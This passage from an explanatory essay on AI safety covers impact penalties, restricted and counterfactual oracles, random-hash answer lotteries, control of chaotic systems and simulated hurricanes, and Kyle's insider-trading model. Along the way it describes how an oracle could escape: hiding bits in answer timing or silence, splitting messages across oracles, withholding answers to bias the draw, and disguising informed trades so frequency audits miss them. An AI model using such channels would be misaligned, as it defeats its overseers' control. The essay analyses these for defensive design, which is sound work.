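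adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀).

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, Q_i is the best the AI could do at auxiliary goal i from then on, and a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and another is to keep Miami dry, each with a value of 10 if the AI does nothing. An answer that causes a hurricane leaves the first value at 10 and reduces the second to 4, so the penalty is λ × 6/20. If keeping Miami dry isn't an auxiliary goal, the penalty is zero.

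The method counts gains in ability as well as losses, which, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. It works well against power-seeking, because an AI that avoids being shut down changes its ability to achieve nearly every goal. For the same reason, even randomly generated auxiliary goals can make an AI behave conservatively, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports from simple simulated environments. But a hurricane or an injured cyclist may barely change the AI's own abilities. A very capable AI also has a loophole. If it could still turn the hurricane away tomorrow, starting the hurricane today hardly changes what it could achieve. It could then do nothing, which carries no penalty, and let the hurricane arrive.

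Filan's two chaotic test cases, adapted from Arbital's reference page *low impact*, concern an AI that cools a data centre. In Chaotic Weather, the AI can do nothing, cool the building normally or start an ice age. Everything it does changes the position of nearly every air molecule, so a measure based on molecules would give normal cooling and an ice age similar scores. A measure based on regional averages could distinguish them. In Chaotic Hurricanes, normal cooling shifts some hurricanes onto empty land. The AI could instead steer them into industrial countries, which would then emit less of the gas that makes cooling difficult. The total number of hurricanes stays about the same, so a measure based only on that number would not detect the attack.

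| What the AI does | Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Cools the building, with unpredictable effects on the weather | Almost no penalty | Almost no penalty |
| Starts an ice age | Large penalty | Large penalty if it changes what the AI could achieve |
| Steers hurricanes into industrial countries | Large penalty if the list covers those countries | Penalty only if an auxiliary goal depends on them |
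| Serves a breakfast that it knows will swing an election | Large penalty if the result is on the list | Penalty only if an auxiliary goal depends on the winner |
| Gives an answer that it knows will cause a hurricane | Large penalty, or none if the answer is exempt | Penalty only if an auxiliary goal depends on the damage |

A better predictor makes the hurricane case harder. If the AI can foresee where normal cooling will send each storm, the list of facts will also show a large impact when those storms move from one empty stretch of land to another. To permit that and forbid the attack, the measure has to give a storm over a city more weight than one over a desert. The designer then has to specify what people care about, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

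### Oracles with a short list of answers

A simpler way to limit an oracle is to let it choose from fewer answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle whose goal is to escape and which can work out a message that would persuade or trick someone into releasing it. They restrict it to a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. For example, an oracle asked which stock will do best over the next week would earn 1 point if its choice came first, 0 if it came last, and a score in between otherwise.

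The list prevents escape if no answer on it leads to escape, but it only partly protects against the hurricane. An oracle choosing between two answers still has one bit of selection, and one choosing among 32 has five bits. A short list helps because it leaves the oracle few futures to choose from, and all of them might be fine.

An oracle could assemble a dangerous message from safe pieces spread over many answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it earn its reward for one question at a time and care about nothing afterwards. The same problem arises with two oracles. Suppose people trust any 5-bit message but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete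 answer, each oracle may supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

An oracle that must tell the truth can still choose whether to answer. This lets it send one bit per question, or a kilobyte over 8,000 questions. An oracle that can say yes, say no or stay silent can send about 1.6 bits per question. If it can also choose the second at which its answer appears, within a 1,024-second window, it can send another 10 bits per question. A designer can easily remove those 10 bits by releasing every answer at a fixed time after the question.

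Some questions also reward an oracle for changing the future. If investors buy whatever stock it says will rise, it can make its own forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it.

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, avoids the problem by rewarding the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system compares it with what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and is shut down before anyone reads its answer. To maximize its reward, it must answer as if nobody will read the answer. It might predict that YES will cause a sneeze and a hurricane, but neither would increase its reward.

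Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the simulated profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it predicted what would happen if nobody saw its predictions. Its users could therefore rely on it only for questions whose answers their reaction would not affect, and only if they could check the hidden predictions automatically.

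### Choosing at random among good answers

All these oracles are safe only if they pursue the reward they were given. On LessWrong, Simon Fischer proposed a scheme for an optimizer with unknown goals of its own. The user defines which outputs are satisfactory, such as designs that pass a set of tests. Before the optimizer starts, the user picks a random *hash function*, a rule that assigns each possible output an effectively random number from 0 to m − 1. The user accepts only a satisfactory output whose number is 0. In effect, this rules out all but one in m of the possible outputs before the optimizer can choose.

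Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ satisfactory outputs, of which 2²⁰ are dangerous, and m is 2⁴⁰. Each dangerous output has a one-in-2⁴⁰ chance of surviving the lottery, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million. About 2²⁰ satisfactory outputs should survive, and the probability that none does is also below one in a million. The optimizer therefore still has about 20 bits of selection, but almost certainly no dangerous outputs to choose from. Raising m to 2⁵⁵ would leave about 32 satisfactory outputs, or 5 bits of selection, with up to a one-in-32 chance that none survives.

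Unlike a quantilizer, the scheme doesn't need a model of human behaviour. It also doesn't rely on the AI to sample honestly at random, because the user can check the output's number. But the optimizer has to work roughly m times as hard to find an output, and the user must choose m without knowing how many outputs are dangerous. Fischer argues that dangerous outputs should be rare, because a plan for taking over the world must be very finely designed. A reader doubted this for the most ambitious tasks, where nearly any successful plan might involve technology that could take over the world.

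Dangerous plans can also be common when the danger doesn't require careful design. Another reader imagined an oracle planning a cancer research project that could use either of two respectable databases, one of which has insecure default settings. If the oracle picks that one, outsiders will eventually find its files and copy it. The oracle needs only one bit to arrange this. A third reader objected that Fischer's lottery doesn't let the oracle decide what its one bit controls, since it only chooses between two complete surviving plans. This restriction helps less than it might seem to, because if half of all satisfactory plans use the insecure database, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the two surviving plans does, against 50 per cent for a single plan drawn at random.

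Chaos gives every answer some chance of causing a hurricane, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose one satisfactory answer in 1,000 leads to a disaster that the oracle can foresee. An oracle that chooses freely among thousands of answers will find such an answer almost every time. If it has only 32 answers left to choose from, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. With only one left, the chance is 0.1 per cent, the same as for an answer drawn at random.

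Randomizing therefore stops the oracle from selecting harmful answers, though they still come up as often as they would by chance. It works only if the oracle doesn't control what goes into the draw. If the oracle proposes 32 candidates for a person to draw from, it can make all 32 harmful. Fischer's lottery avoids this because it takes place before the oracle proposes anything.

A hostile oracle can still influence which answer the user gets by pretending to have found nothing when the single surviving answer is harmless. If the user tries again with a new hash function, the oracle gets another chance, and after about 700 tries the odds are even that a disastrous answer has come up. Fischer warns that a user might also respond to silence by lowering m until dangerous outputs survive. Comparing several different oracles might expose one that was withholding answers, unless all of them followed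 the same strategy.

Many questions have only one true answer, so only the wording and the moment of delivery can be randomized. Randomizing those after the oracle has answered would probably stop it from planning a sneeze, because it couldn't know what the person would be doing when the answer appeared. Randomizing wouldn't help with the theorem in wedrifid's example, which leads to the same energy technology whenever the answer arrives.

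## Steering chaotic systems with small pushes

A *chaotic system* is one in which small differences grow exponentially, so long-range prediction needs extreme precision. In weather, the best-known example, this makes it very hard to plan a sneeze that would prevent a hurricane. But the same growth also magnifies a deliberate push. Engineers have used this to steer unstable systems with very little force, and researchers have begun to try it on simulated storms.

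### Error growth in pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied how chaos limits AI, uses a simplified pinball table to show how fast errors grow. A ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers. Each bumper has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is at least 5 cm.

Suppose a player knows the ball's line of approach only to within a small distance d. Two lines that far apart meet the curved bumper at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and the angle between those directions is at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles the angle. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, the two possible paths are at least

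(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. After N bounces, the uncertainty is at least 5^N × d. An error of one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, grows to 1.6 cm in six bounces, and the player can then hardly tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only log 1,000 / log 5, or about 4.3, more bounces.

An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces. Heninger treats this as the limit for any intelligence, arguing that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more exactly. That limit is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which takes about 22 bounces to grow to 2.4 cm. The argument still holds, though, because making the placement ten million times more precise adds only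 about ten bounces.

The *predictability horizon* is the time after which a forecast from given measurements is no better than a guess from long-run averages. When errors grow at a steady rate λ, it is roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error the system allows. The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent.

### Small pushes grow too

Moving the ball sideways by a micrometre before the first bounce moves it by 1.6 cm after the sixth. A player who knew the path well enough could therefore steer the ball with a push too small to see. But the bounces magnify the player's measurement error by the same factor as the push, so a single push works only if it is larger than the error.

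In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published one of the first methods for controlling chaos (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026, *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*). A chaotic system often passes close to a regular cycle that it could follow forever, but it soon leaves because the cycle is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. In Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method, a controller waits until the system comes near such a cycle by itself, then makes a small change to an adjustable setting so that the system's own motion carries it back towards the cycle. The controller repeats this whenever the system starts to drift.

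In a textbook model of an animal population, if x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is r × x × (1 − x), where r is the growth rate. At r = 3.9 the population fluctuates chaotically, although it would stay at 0.7436 if it landed there exactly. Close to that value, each year multiplies the deviation by −1.9, so a deviation of 0.001 grows as large as the chaotic fluctuations within about ten years. A controller can cancel it by raising r for one year by about ten times the deviation, here from 3.9 to 3.91. Imperfect measurements and outside disturbances will leave a new small deviation, which the controller cancels the following year. It never has to forecast more than one year ahead. But it must first wait for the population to come close enough to 0.7436, and halving the largest permitted change in r roughly doubles that wait.

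NASA used the sensitivity of a real system, the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun, to redirect its ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. In that system, a slight change of speed at the right moment can become a large change of course. The craft had studied the solar wind since 1978 from an orbit around a balance point between the Earth and the Sun, and it had only a little fuel for the trip. Beginning in June 1982, its controllers used fifteen engine firings and five passes of the Moon, the last about 120 km above the surface, to send it out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985 it flew through the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. The controllers had advantages that nobody has with the weather. They knew the equations almost perfectly, very little disturbs a spacecraft, and they could measure its path by radio and correct it for over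 a year.

### Holding a toy atmosphere in place

Meteorologists test such ideas on a model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It reduces convection, the churning of air heated from below, to three numbers:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x is the strength of the churning, and y and z describe temperature differences. Plotted over time, the three numbers trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. The system circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict.

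Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the system on one wing. One run of the model served as "nature", and the controller could observe it only through noisy measurements. The controller worked as follows:

1. Every eight time steps, it received new measurements and updated three estimates of nature's state.
2. It ran all three estimates forward, by about 300 steps (four circuits of a wing) in one version.
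3. If any of the three forecasts crossed to the other wing, it compared a forecast that crossed with one that did not, and used the difference between them to set the direction of its pushes.
4. It pushed nature slightly at each of the next seven steps, then measured again.

With the longer forecasts, pushes smaller than 3 per cent of the measurement error were enough, but pushes in random directions did not work. In a sample run, each push was 0.05 in size, while the controller's estimate of each variable was typically off by 0.32. The controller could succeed with pushes smaller than its own uncertainty because it did not rely on any single push, and because comparing the forecasts showed it which direction mattered. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), the system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80 per cent of the time. In a follow-up study, *Control simulation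 experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023), the controller prevented extreme events in a larger Lorenz model that it could observe only in part.

Liu and colleagues had their controller act only when the system was especially unstable, measured by how fast nearby paths were separating at that moment. The controller then searched for the weakest pushes that would keep the system within bounds over the next ten steps. The researchers added random noise throughout. In a run of 2,000 steps, the controller intervened at 201 and prevented every crossing of the bounds. A simpler controller that reacted only to the system's position used more energy and did worse.

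The pushes used between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the system's energy. Energy in these models is the square of size, so the pushes were larger than those fractions suggest, at about 1 to 3 per cent of the size of the state itself. In a second model, which represents the jet stream and the eddies around it, the controller's pushes stayed below 2 per cent of the energy for most of the run, or about 14 per cent of the size.

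When Liu and colleagues started the system near the boundary between the wings, at first the controller could not stay within its energy limit and still stop the system from crossing. Its early pushes were larger, with more than 0.5 per cent of the system's energy. An agent that wants to use little force has to act well before the outcome is settled, while it is still hard to predict.

### Nudging simulated hurricanes

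In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, the same group (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) propose steering dangerous weather with small, well-timed disturbances, and they move on to testing real weather events in Aurora, an AI weather model. They searched the weather upstream of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012, for places where small differences would grow fastest. Changing the air there once, seven days before landfall, moved the simulated storm's track by about 322 km. In a similar test on the Texas freeze of 2021, a small disturbance made the coldest point about 10°C warmer. In a third test, on a band of moist air that brings heavy rain, the moisture carried by the band fell by only about 5 per cent, even under favourable conditions.

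Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, asked instead whether small changes could make an ordinary storm disastrous. In 2022, Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic and came ashore in Canada. They tried to make a simulated Fiona turn west and hit the coast where Sandy had. They used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network and lets a computer work out how each starting value affects the result. Their program ran a two-day forecast, adjusted the starting weather to lower the pressure at the target, and repeated this 1,000 times, with a penalty for large adjustments.

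The altered Fiona turned sharply west and reached the target with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's was 940 hPa. Without the changes, the model's Fiona stayed near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms after the same treatment.

Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane. When the researchers kept only the changes to the storm itself, it followed nearly its original course. The changes elsewhere, mainly to a trough in the jet stream, brought it to the coast with a central pressure of 954 hPa.

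Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures, and none produced anything like the altered storm. A random change therefore probably has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of producing such a storm, so finding a change that does takes more than 8 bits of selection.

### How large the pushes were

The pushes in these studies are small by the standards of weather. In the Aurora tests, each nudge warmed the air at two or three sites by roughly 7 to 10°C and changed its humidity. Warming a block of air 25 km square and 1 km deep by 8°C takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, enough to boil 15 billion one-litre kettles, or nearly two for every person alive. A plane would not have to carry this energy if seeding a cloud could release it from water already there, but Huang and colleagues list how to deliver the push among their unsolved problems.

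In the Fiona experiment, the search lowered the initial pressure at the storm's centre by 8 hPa, equivalent to removing about 80 kilograms of air from above each square metre there, and made other changes across the map. (The other four hurricanes needed initial changes of only 0 to 4 hPa at the centre.) No email, sneeze or oracle's answer directly does anything comparable. These experiments show that a well-aimed push on the scale of a weather system can change a simulated hurricane. They don't show whether anyone could aim a push as small as one person's action.

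For some agents, however, a larger push could be an ordinary action. China runs the world's largest weather-modification programme, and the United Arab Emirates regularly seeds clouds for rain. An AI that scheduled flights for such a programme could choose where and when to seed, as its human predecessors did. Its influence would depend on how much seeding changes the weather. Miyoshi and Sun report that seeding has had limited success, partly because it needs air that already holds more water vapour than it normally can.

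### How far ahead anyone can see

In pinball, better measurement always lets you predict somewhat further ahead, up to a limit set by quantum mechanics. In the atmosphere, it may help less because smaller disturbances grow faster, a pattern meteorologists call the *butterfly effect* in the strict sense. An error in one cloud spreads to its neighbours within hours, while an error the size of a country takes days to spread across a continent.

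This could set an absolute limit. Suppose the last stage of growth takes five days, the stage before it two and a half, the one before that one and a quarter, and so on. However many stages there are, they add up to less than ten days, so no improvement in measurement can push the horizon past ten days.

The series also bears on whether an agent could act before quantum noise has time to grow. A push large enough to enter two stages from the end takes effect in 7.5 days, 2.5 days sooner than the smallest possible disturbance. A push that enters ten stages from the end takes 9.99 days, only 14 minutes less than the smallest disturbance. If the weather works like this, a sneeze would take effect almost no sooner than quantum noise. Its effects would also mix with those of every other sneeze, passing lorry and flock of birds, and the agent would need to know about all of them.

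The limit on predicting the real atmosphere has long been estimated at around two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later studies they review, which used better models, found a limit of about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill out to about 23 days.

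Vonich and Hakim argue that weather can be predicted further ahead. They took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and adjusted its starting data until its forecasts matched the weather that had actually occurred. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average, and never by less than 77 per cent. With more precise arithmetic and a longer fitting period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, by a common standard, and had detectable skill until day 33.

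Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on the weather that followed. The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. They reduced the error after four days by 62 per cent in GraphCast, but by 21 per cent in a different model, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent relying on one imperfect model should expect much of its apparent foresight to fail in the real atmosphere.

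Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors at small scales may have only a weak effect on large ones. If so, the atmosphere would be easier to predict, but a sneeze would also change it less. If the small scales do have a strong effect, a sneeze matters more, but its result becomes almost impossible to foresee. Either way, an agent would struggle to direct a hurricane with one small act.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

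AI weather models are chaotic, but the leading ones do not reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense. In GraphCast, the difference between two forecasts with nearly identical starting states doubles about once a day. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to training data that leaves out small and fast processes. They trained six forecasting networks of the same design on a Lorenz model with slow and fast variables, each with a different amount of detail. The network with the most detail reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the least. A network trained only on the large scales apparently learns the average effect of the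 small ones without their instability.

They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something resembling it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may be unrelated to the butterfly effect, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and each run adds error.

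Newer models that produce a range of forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 forecasts from each of four such models, all starting on the same day in June 2021. In every model, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. At scales of about 400 km, however, the differences between NeuralGCM's forecasts began less than a tenth as large as those in a leading physics-based system and did not grow as expected. In the other three models, the differences at that scale were already near their maximum at the start, so the comparison is a weak test of them.

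Hassanzadeh and colleagues list Aurora and NeuralGCM, both used in the hurricane experiments, among the models that lack the butterfly effect. In those models, fast-growing disturbances from smaller scales do not interfere with a planned push, so the storms are probably easier to steer than real ones. The models may also understate the effect of a very small push, and they cannot represent a sneeze. Another problem is that the experiments used the same model to plan each push and to simulate the weather. Hakim and Agrawal provided a partly independent check by running their altered Fiona in two finer versions of NeuralGCM with separately trained networks. The storm still struck within one coarse grid cell of the target, at 927 and 929 hPa, though even the finer versions do not resolve a hurricane's core.

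### Does chaos limit superintelligence?

Heninger concludes from pinball and similar systems that some abilities have low limits that no amount of intelligence can raise. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from Heninger's investigation, applies this to a story like the hurricane one. In it, an AI in a box says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events beyond human understanding that ends in catastrophe. The page calls this argument "ridiculous" because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

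The argument extends to people, because chaotic activity in neurons can make a prediction fail in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. If an AI cannot simulate a person's exact response to each possible remark, it cannot manipulate them by testing remarks in simulation first. Heninger allows that some behaviour is still predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because their average behaviour is stable.

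Critics objected most strongly to the inference that because nobody can predict the ball, nobody can play consistently well. Heninger acknowledges that expert players avoid the bumpers by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it. To the critics, this shows that the twelve-bounce limit is a poor guide to how well anyone can play, because good players avoid situations where they would need to predict a thirteenth bounce. Likewise, someone worried about hurricane damage could stop subsidizing houses on the coast without needing a weather forecast.

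Critics also argued that unstable systems are the easiest to steer for anyone who can predict them. One critic said that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another. A fast controller can manage with poor predictions and weak pushes, as in a fusion reactor, where magnets contain a turbulent plasma by reacting before it can escape. Another objection was that Heninger's reasoning would also rule out things humans have already done. Humans build cities and have reached the Moon in the same chaotic world, so chaos alone cannot show that there is little room to improve on human ability.

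A participant in the debate pointed out a weakness in the steering argument. An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and faster-reacting controllers can cancel its pushes even if they know much less.

Both sides are right about different plans. The tone-of-voice plot depends on one push still having its intended effect after a long series of chaotic events, with no chance to correct it, so Heninger has good reason to dismiss it. But a capable agent would not choose that plan if it had a more predictable one. Heninger also rejects the conclusion that chaos limits a superintelligence enough for humans with specialised AI tools to compete with it, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

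### What frequent correction changes

Suppose a player wants to keep the pinball within half a millimetre of a chosen path for 30 bounces. With a single push at the start, the player would have to place the ball to within 5 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, which is far more precise than quantum mechanics allows. If the player can measure and push the ball after every bounce, they need only the precision required for one bounce, a tenth of a millimetre, because they can correct the error when it reaches half a millimetre at the next bounce. For the same reason, Heninger accepts that people might partly control the weather, provided they adjust their efforts every day.

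Correcting the ball's path also requires selecting the right pushes, which matters for a limit on ordinary actions. Because the uncertainty grows fivefold at each bounce, the player must distinguish at least five possible positions and have a different push ready for each. That takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of selection per bounce, and about 70 bits for thirty bounces. Someone who picked among the five pushes at random would keep the ball on its path for all thirty bounces about once in 10²¹ games. A quantilizer that samples whole plans with q = 0.01 has 6.6 bits in total, too few for even three bounces. One that quantilizes each push separately has no fixed limit on its total bits, and with q = 0.2 it could keep the ball on its path indefinitely.

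Choosing between two futures with a single early act might take just one bit of selection, which hardly any cap would prevent. The main obstacle to such a distant effect is unpredictability, because chaos makes the act very hard to aim. A cap on total selection is a better defence against an agent that keeps watching and adjusting, such as an assistant that sends emails every day and reads the replies, or a trading system in an unstable market. An oracle that shuts down before anyone reads its answer cannot make such corrections.

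People can also use correction defensively. If a second player measured the ball at every bounce and returned it to its usual path, they would correct a push of one micrometre along with the ordinary errors, without knowing that anyone had made it. Autopilots and power-grid controllers continually correct the disturbances they can detect, but nobody does this for the weather.

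## Informed trades that look like ordinary trades

Unlike the weather, traders in a financial market react to what they think other people know. A trader who sees a large order for a company's shares may suspect that the buyer knows something, and raise the price. Markets therefore show how much a better predictor can gain when other people are on guard but can't tell which actions are the predictor's.

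The standard model comes from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which imagines a market for one share. An *insider* knows what the share will be worth when trading ends. *Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as to pay for a house. *Market makers* are dealers who take the other side of everyone's orders and set the price. They see only the total of the insider's and noise traders' orders, not who sent which part.

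### One round of trading

Let v be the share's true value, which is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. Let u be the noise traders' net order, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u, and let x be the insider's order. Purchases are positive and sales negative. The insider chooses x knowing v but not u. The market makers then see y = x + u. Because they compete, they make no profit on average, so they set the price equal to their best estimate of v given y.

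Suppose their rule is p = p₀ + λy, so that each extra share in the total order raises the price by λ. The insider expects to pay p₀ + λx, and so expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

A bigger order earns money on more shares but worsens the price of all of them. The order size that maximizes expected profit is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ).

The market makers know that the insider trades this way, though they don't know v. Write the insider's rule as x = β(v − p₀), where β = 1/2λ. The best estimate of v from y then has the slope

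λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²).

Solving the two equations together gives

β = σ_u/σ_v,  λ = σ_v/2σ_u,  expected profit = σ_v σ_u/2.

Suppose the share is worth $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. The insider then trades 1,000 shares for every dollar by which the true value differs from $100, and each 1,000 shares in the total order move the price by 50 cents. If the true value is $110, the insider buys 10,000 shares. If the noise traders' orders happen to cancel out, the price rises to $105, and the insider makes $5 on each share, or $50,000. The insider's average profit over all possible values is also $50,000, and since the market makers break even, the noise traders lose that amount on average.

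The profit from even perfect knowledge is therefore limited by how much other people trade. If the noise traders double their trading, the insider can trade twice as much at the same prices and earn twice the profit. Without their orders, which Kyle calls "camouflage", the insider earns nothing, because the market makers can work out v from the insider's order.

Çetin (2018), in *Mathematics of Market Microstructure under Asymmetric Information*, points out that the model also works if the insider has only an imperfect signal of the share's value. The insider then trades on the best estimate the signal allows, and the expected profit is proportional to the signal's correlation with the true value. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in value, but still gives the insider 10 per cent of the profit from perfect knowledge, or $5,000 a day in the example.

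The insider's order and the noise traders' net order have the same normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. Over a thousand days, the insider would buy as often as the noise traders are net buyers, and in a similar range of amounts. Only the timing would differ, because the insider buys when the share is worth more than $100 and sells when it is worth less.

The insider's trading isn't perfectly hidden in this version of the model. The insider's order adds to the noise, so the total order has a standard deviation of about 14,100 shares instead of 10,000. Market makers with long records could tell from the larger swings that an insider was trading, though not what the insider knew on any particular day.

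### Trading all day

Kyle also analyzed a version in which the insider can trade continuously throughout the day, and Kerry Back made it mathematically rigorous in 1992. The insider splits the order into tiny pieces and pays a different price for each, which doubles the expected profit to σ_v σ_u, or $100,000 in the example. The larger swings in the total order disappear, and the order flow looks to the market makers exactly as it would if only the noise traders were trading. *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon* (2016) calls such trades "inconspicuous".

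A coin trick shows how an informed choice can look like an ordinary one. Suppose a magician secretly decides how many heads will come up in 100 tosses, choosing each number with the probability it would have for a fair coin. The magician then picks at random one of the sequences with that many heads and performs it. However many times the audience watches, the sequences have exactly the same probabilities as fair tosses, even though the magician knows the number of heads in advance each time.

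Kyle's insider does the same with the day's order flow. With continuous trading, each 1,000 shares move the price by $1, so a share priced at $100 but worth $110 will reach its true value if the total order for the day is 10,000 shares. At each moment, the insider trades at the pace that would bring the total to 10,000 by the close. If the total is 4,000 at midday, the insider buys at a pace of 6,000 shares per half-day. If the noise traders have pushed the total to 13,000, the insider sells. The true value varies from day to day just as the noise traders' total would, so nobody watching the flow can tell that someone is choosing where it ends.

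The insider's individual trades are small. In a trading day of 390 minutes, the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of about 500 shares a minute, and the insider starts by buying about 26 shares a minute. These purchases matter because they keep going in one direction, while the noise traders' orders largely cancel out. Kyle observes that the insider accounts for little of the trading volume but determines the closing price.

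The insider makes half of the $100,000 by correcting the noise traders' mistakes. Even if the share is worth the $100 everyone expects, the insider can earn $50,000 on average by buying whenever random sales push the price below $100 and selling whenever random purchases push it above. Much of the insider's advantage comes from being able to respond to price changes, like the player who nudged the pinball after every bounce.

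This disguise depends on market makers seeing only total orders. An auditor who could see each account separately would notice that one traded far more smoothly than the rest.

### A check on frequencies and what it misses

An AI can buy and sell as often overall as a human does while its trades still depend on a hidden fact, just as the emails sent at a different fatal second each day did. Suppose a human fund manager buys shares on half of all days and sells on the other half, without knowing which way the price will move next. An AI that knows the next day's price then takes over. The price is equally likely to rise or fall, and the AI buys only before it rises.

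| | Before a rise | Before a fall | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human buys | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AI buys | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Only the first two columns show a difference, and an auditor can't fill them in without knowing what the AI knew.

This can be put exactly. If the human's choices don't depend on the hidden fact, then

average KL given the hidden fact = KL of the overall frequencies + mutual information.

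*Mutual information* measures how much someone could learn about the hidden fact from seeing the action. In the table, the overall frequencies match, so the KL divergence between them is zero. But the action reveals the hidden fact completely, so the mutual information is one bit per day. An auditor who compares overall frequencies measures the KL divergence and misses the mutual information. A quantilizer's cap limits both, but any cap that allows a likelihood ratio of 2 still permits the behaviour in the table.

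In markets, the hidden fact usually comes out later, so an auditor can check the trades afterwards. Suppose the AI correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall the next day on only 60 per cent of days. Over 20 days it would typically be right 12 times, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Over 250 days it would typically be right 150 times, more than three standard deviations above the 125 expected by chance. The auditor can therefore catch even a modest predictor, but only after it has made most of a year's trades, and only by checking them against the fact it was predicting. If the AI chose its trades to affect something else, such as a rival company's ability to borrow, comparing them with the next day's prices would not reveal this.

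A strong result also wouldn't prove that the AI had done anything wrong. In the United States, someone who works out a share's value from public information is generally free to trade on it, even if their analysis is far better than everyone else's. The insider in Kyle's model also makes prices more accurate. One round of trading puts half of the insider's private information into the price, and a day of continuous trading puts all of it in. A predictor in a market does most damage when it has a reason to push prices away from true values, or when the market is so fragile that a normal order can break it.

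### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a normal kind of order appears to have done this without any foresight. US markets were already falling on bad news about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against losses on shares it owned.

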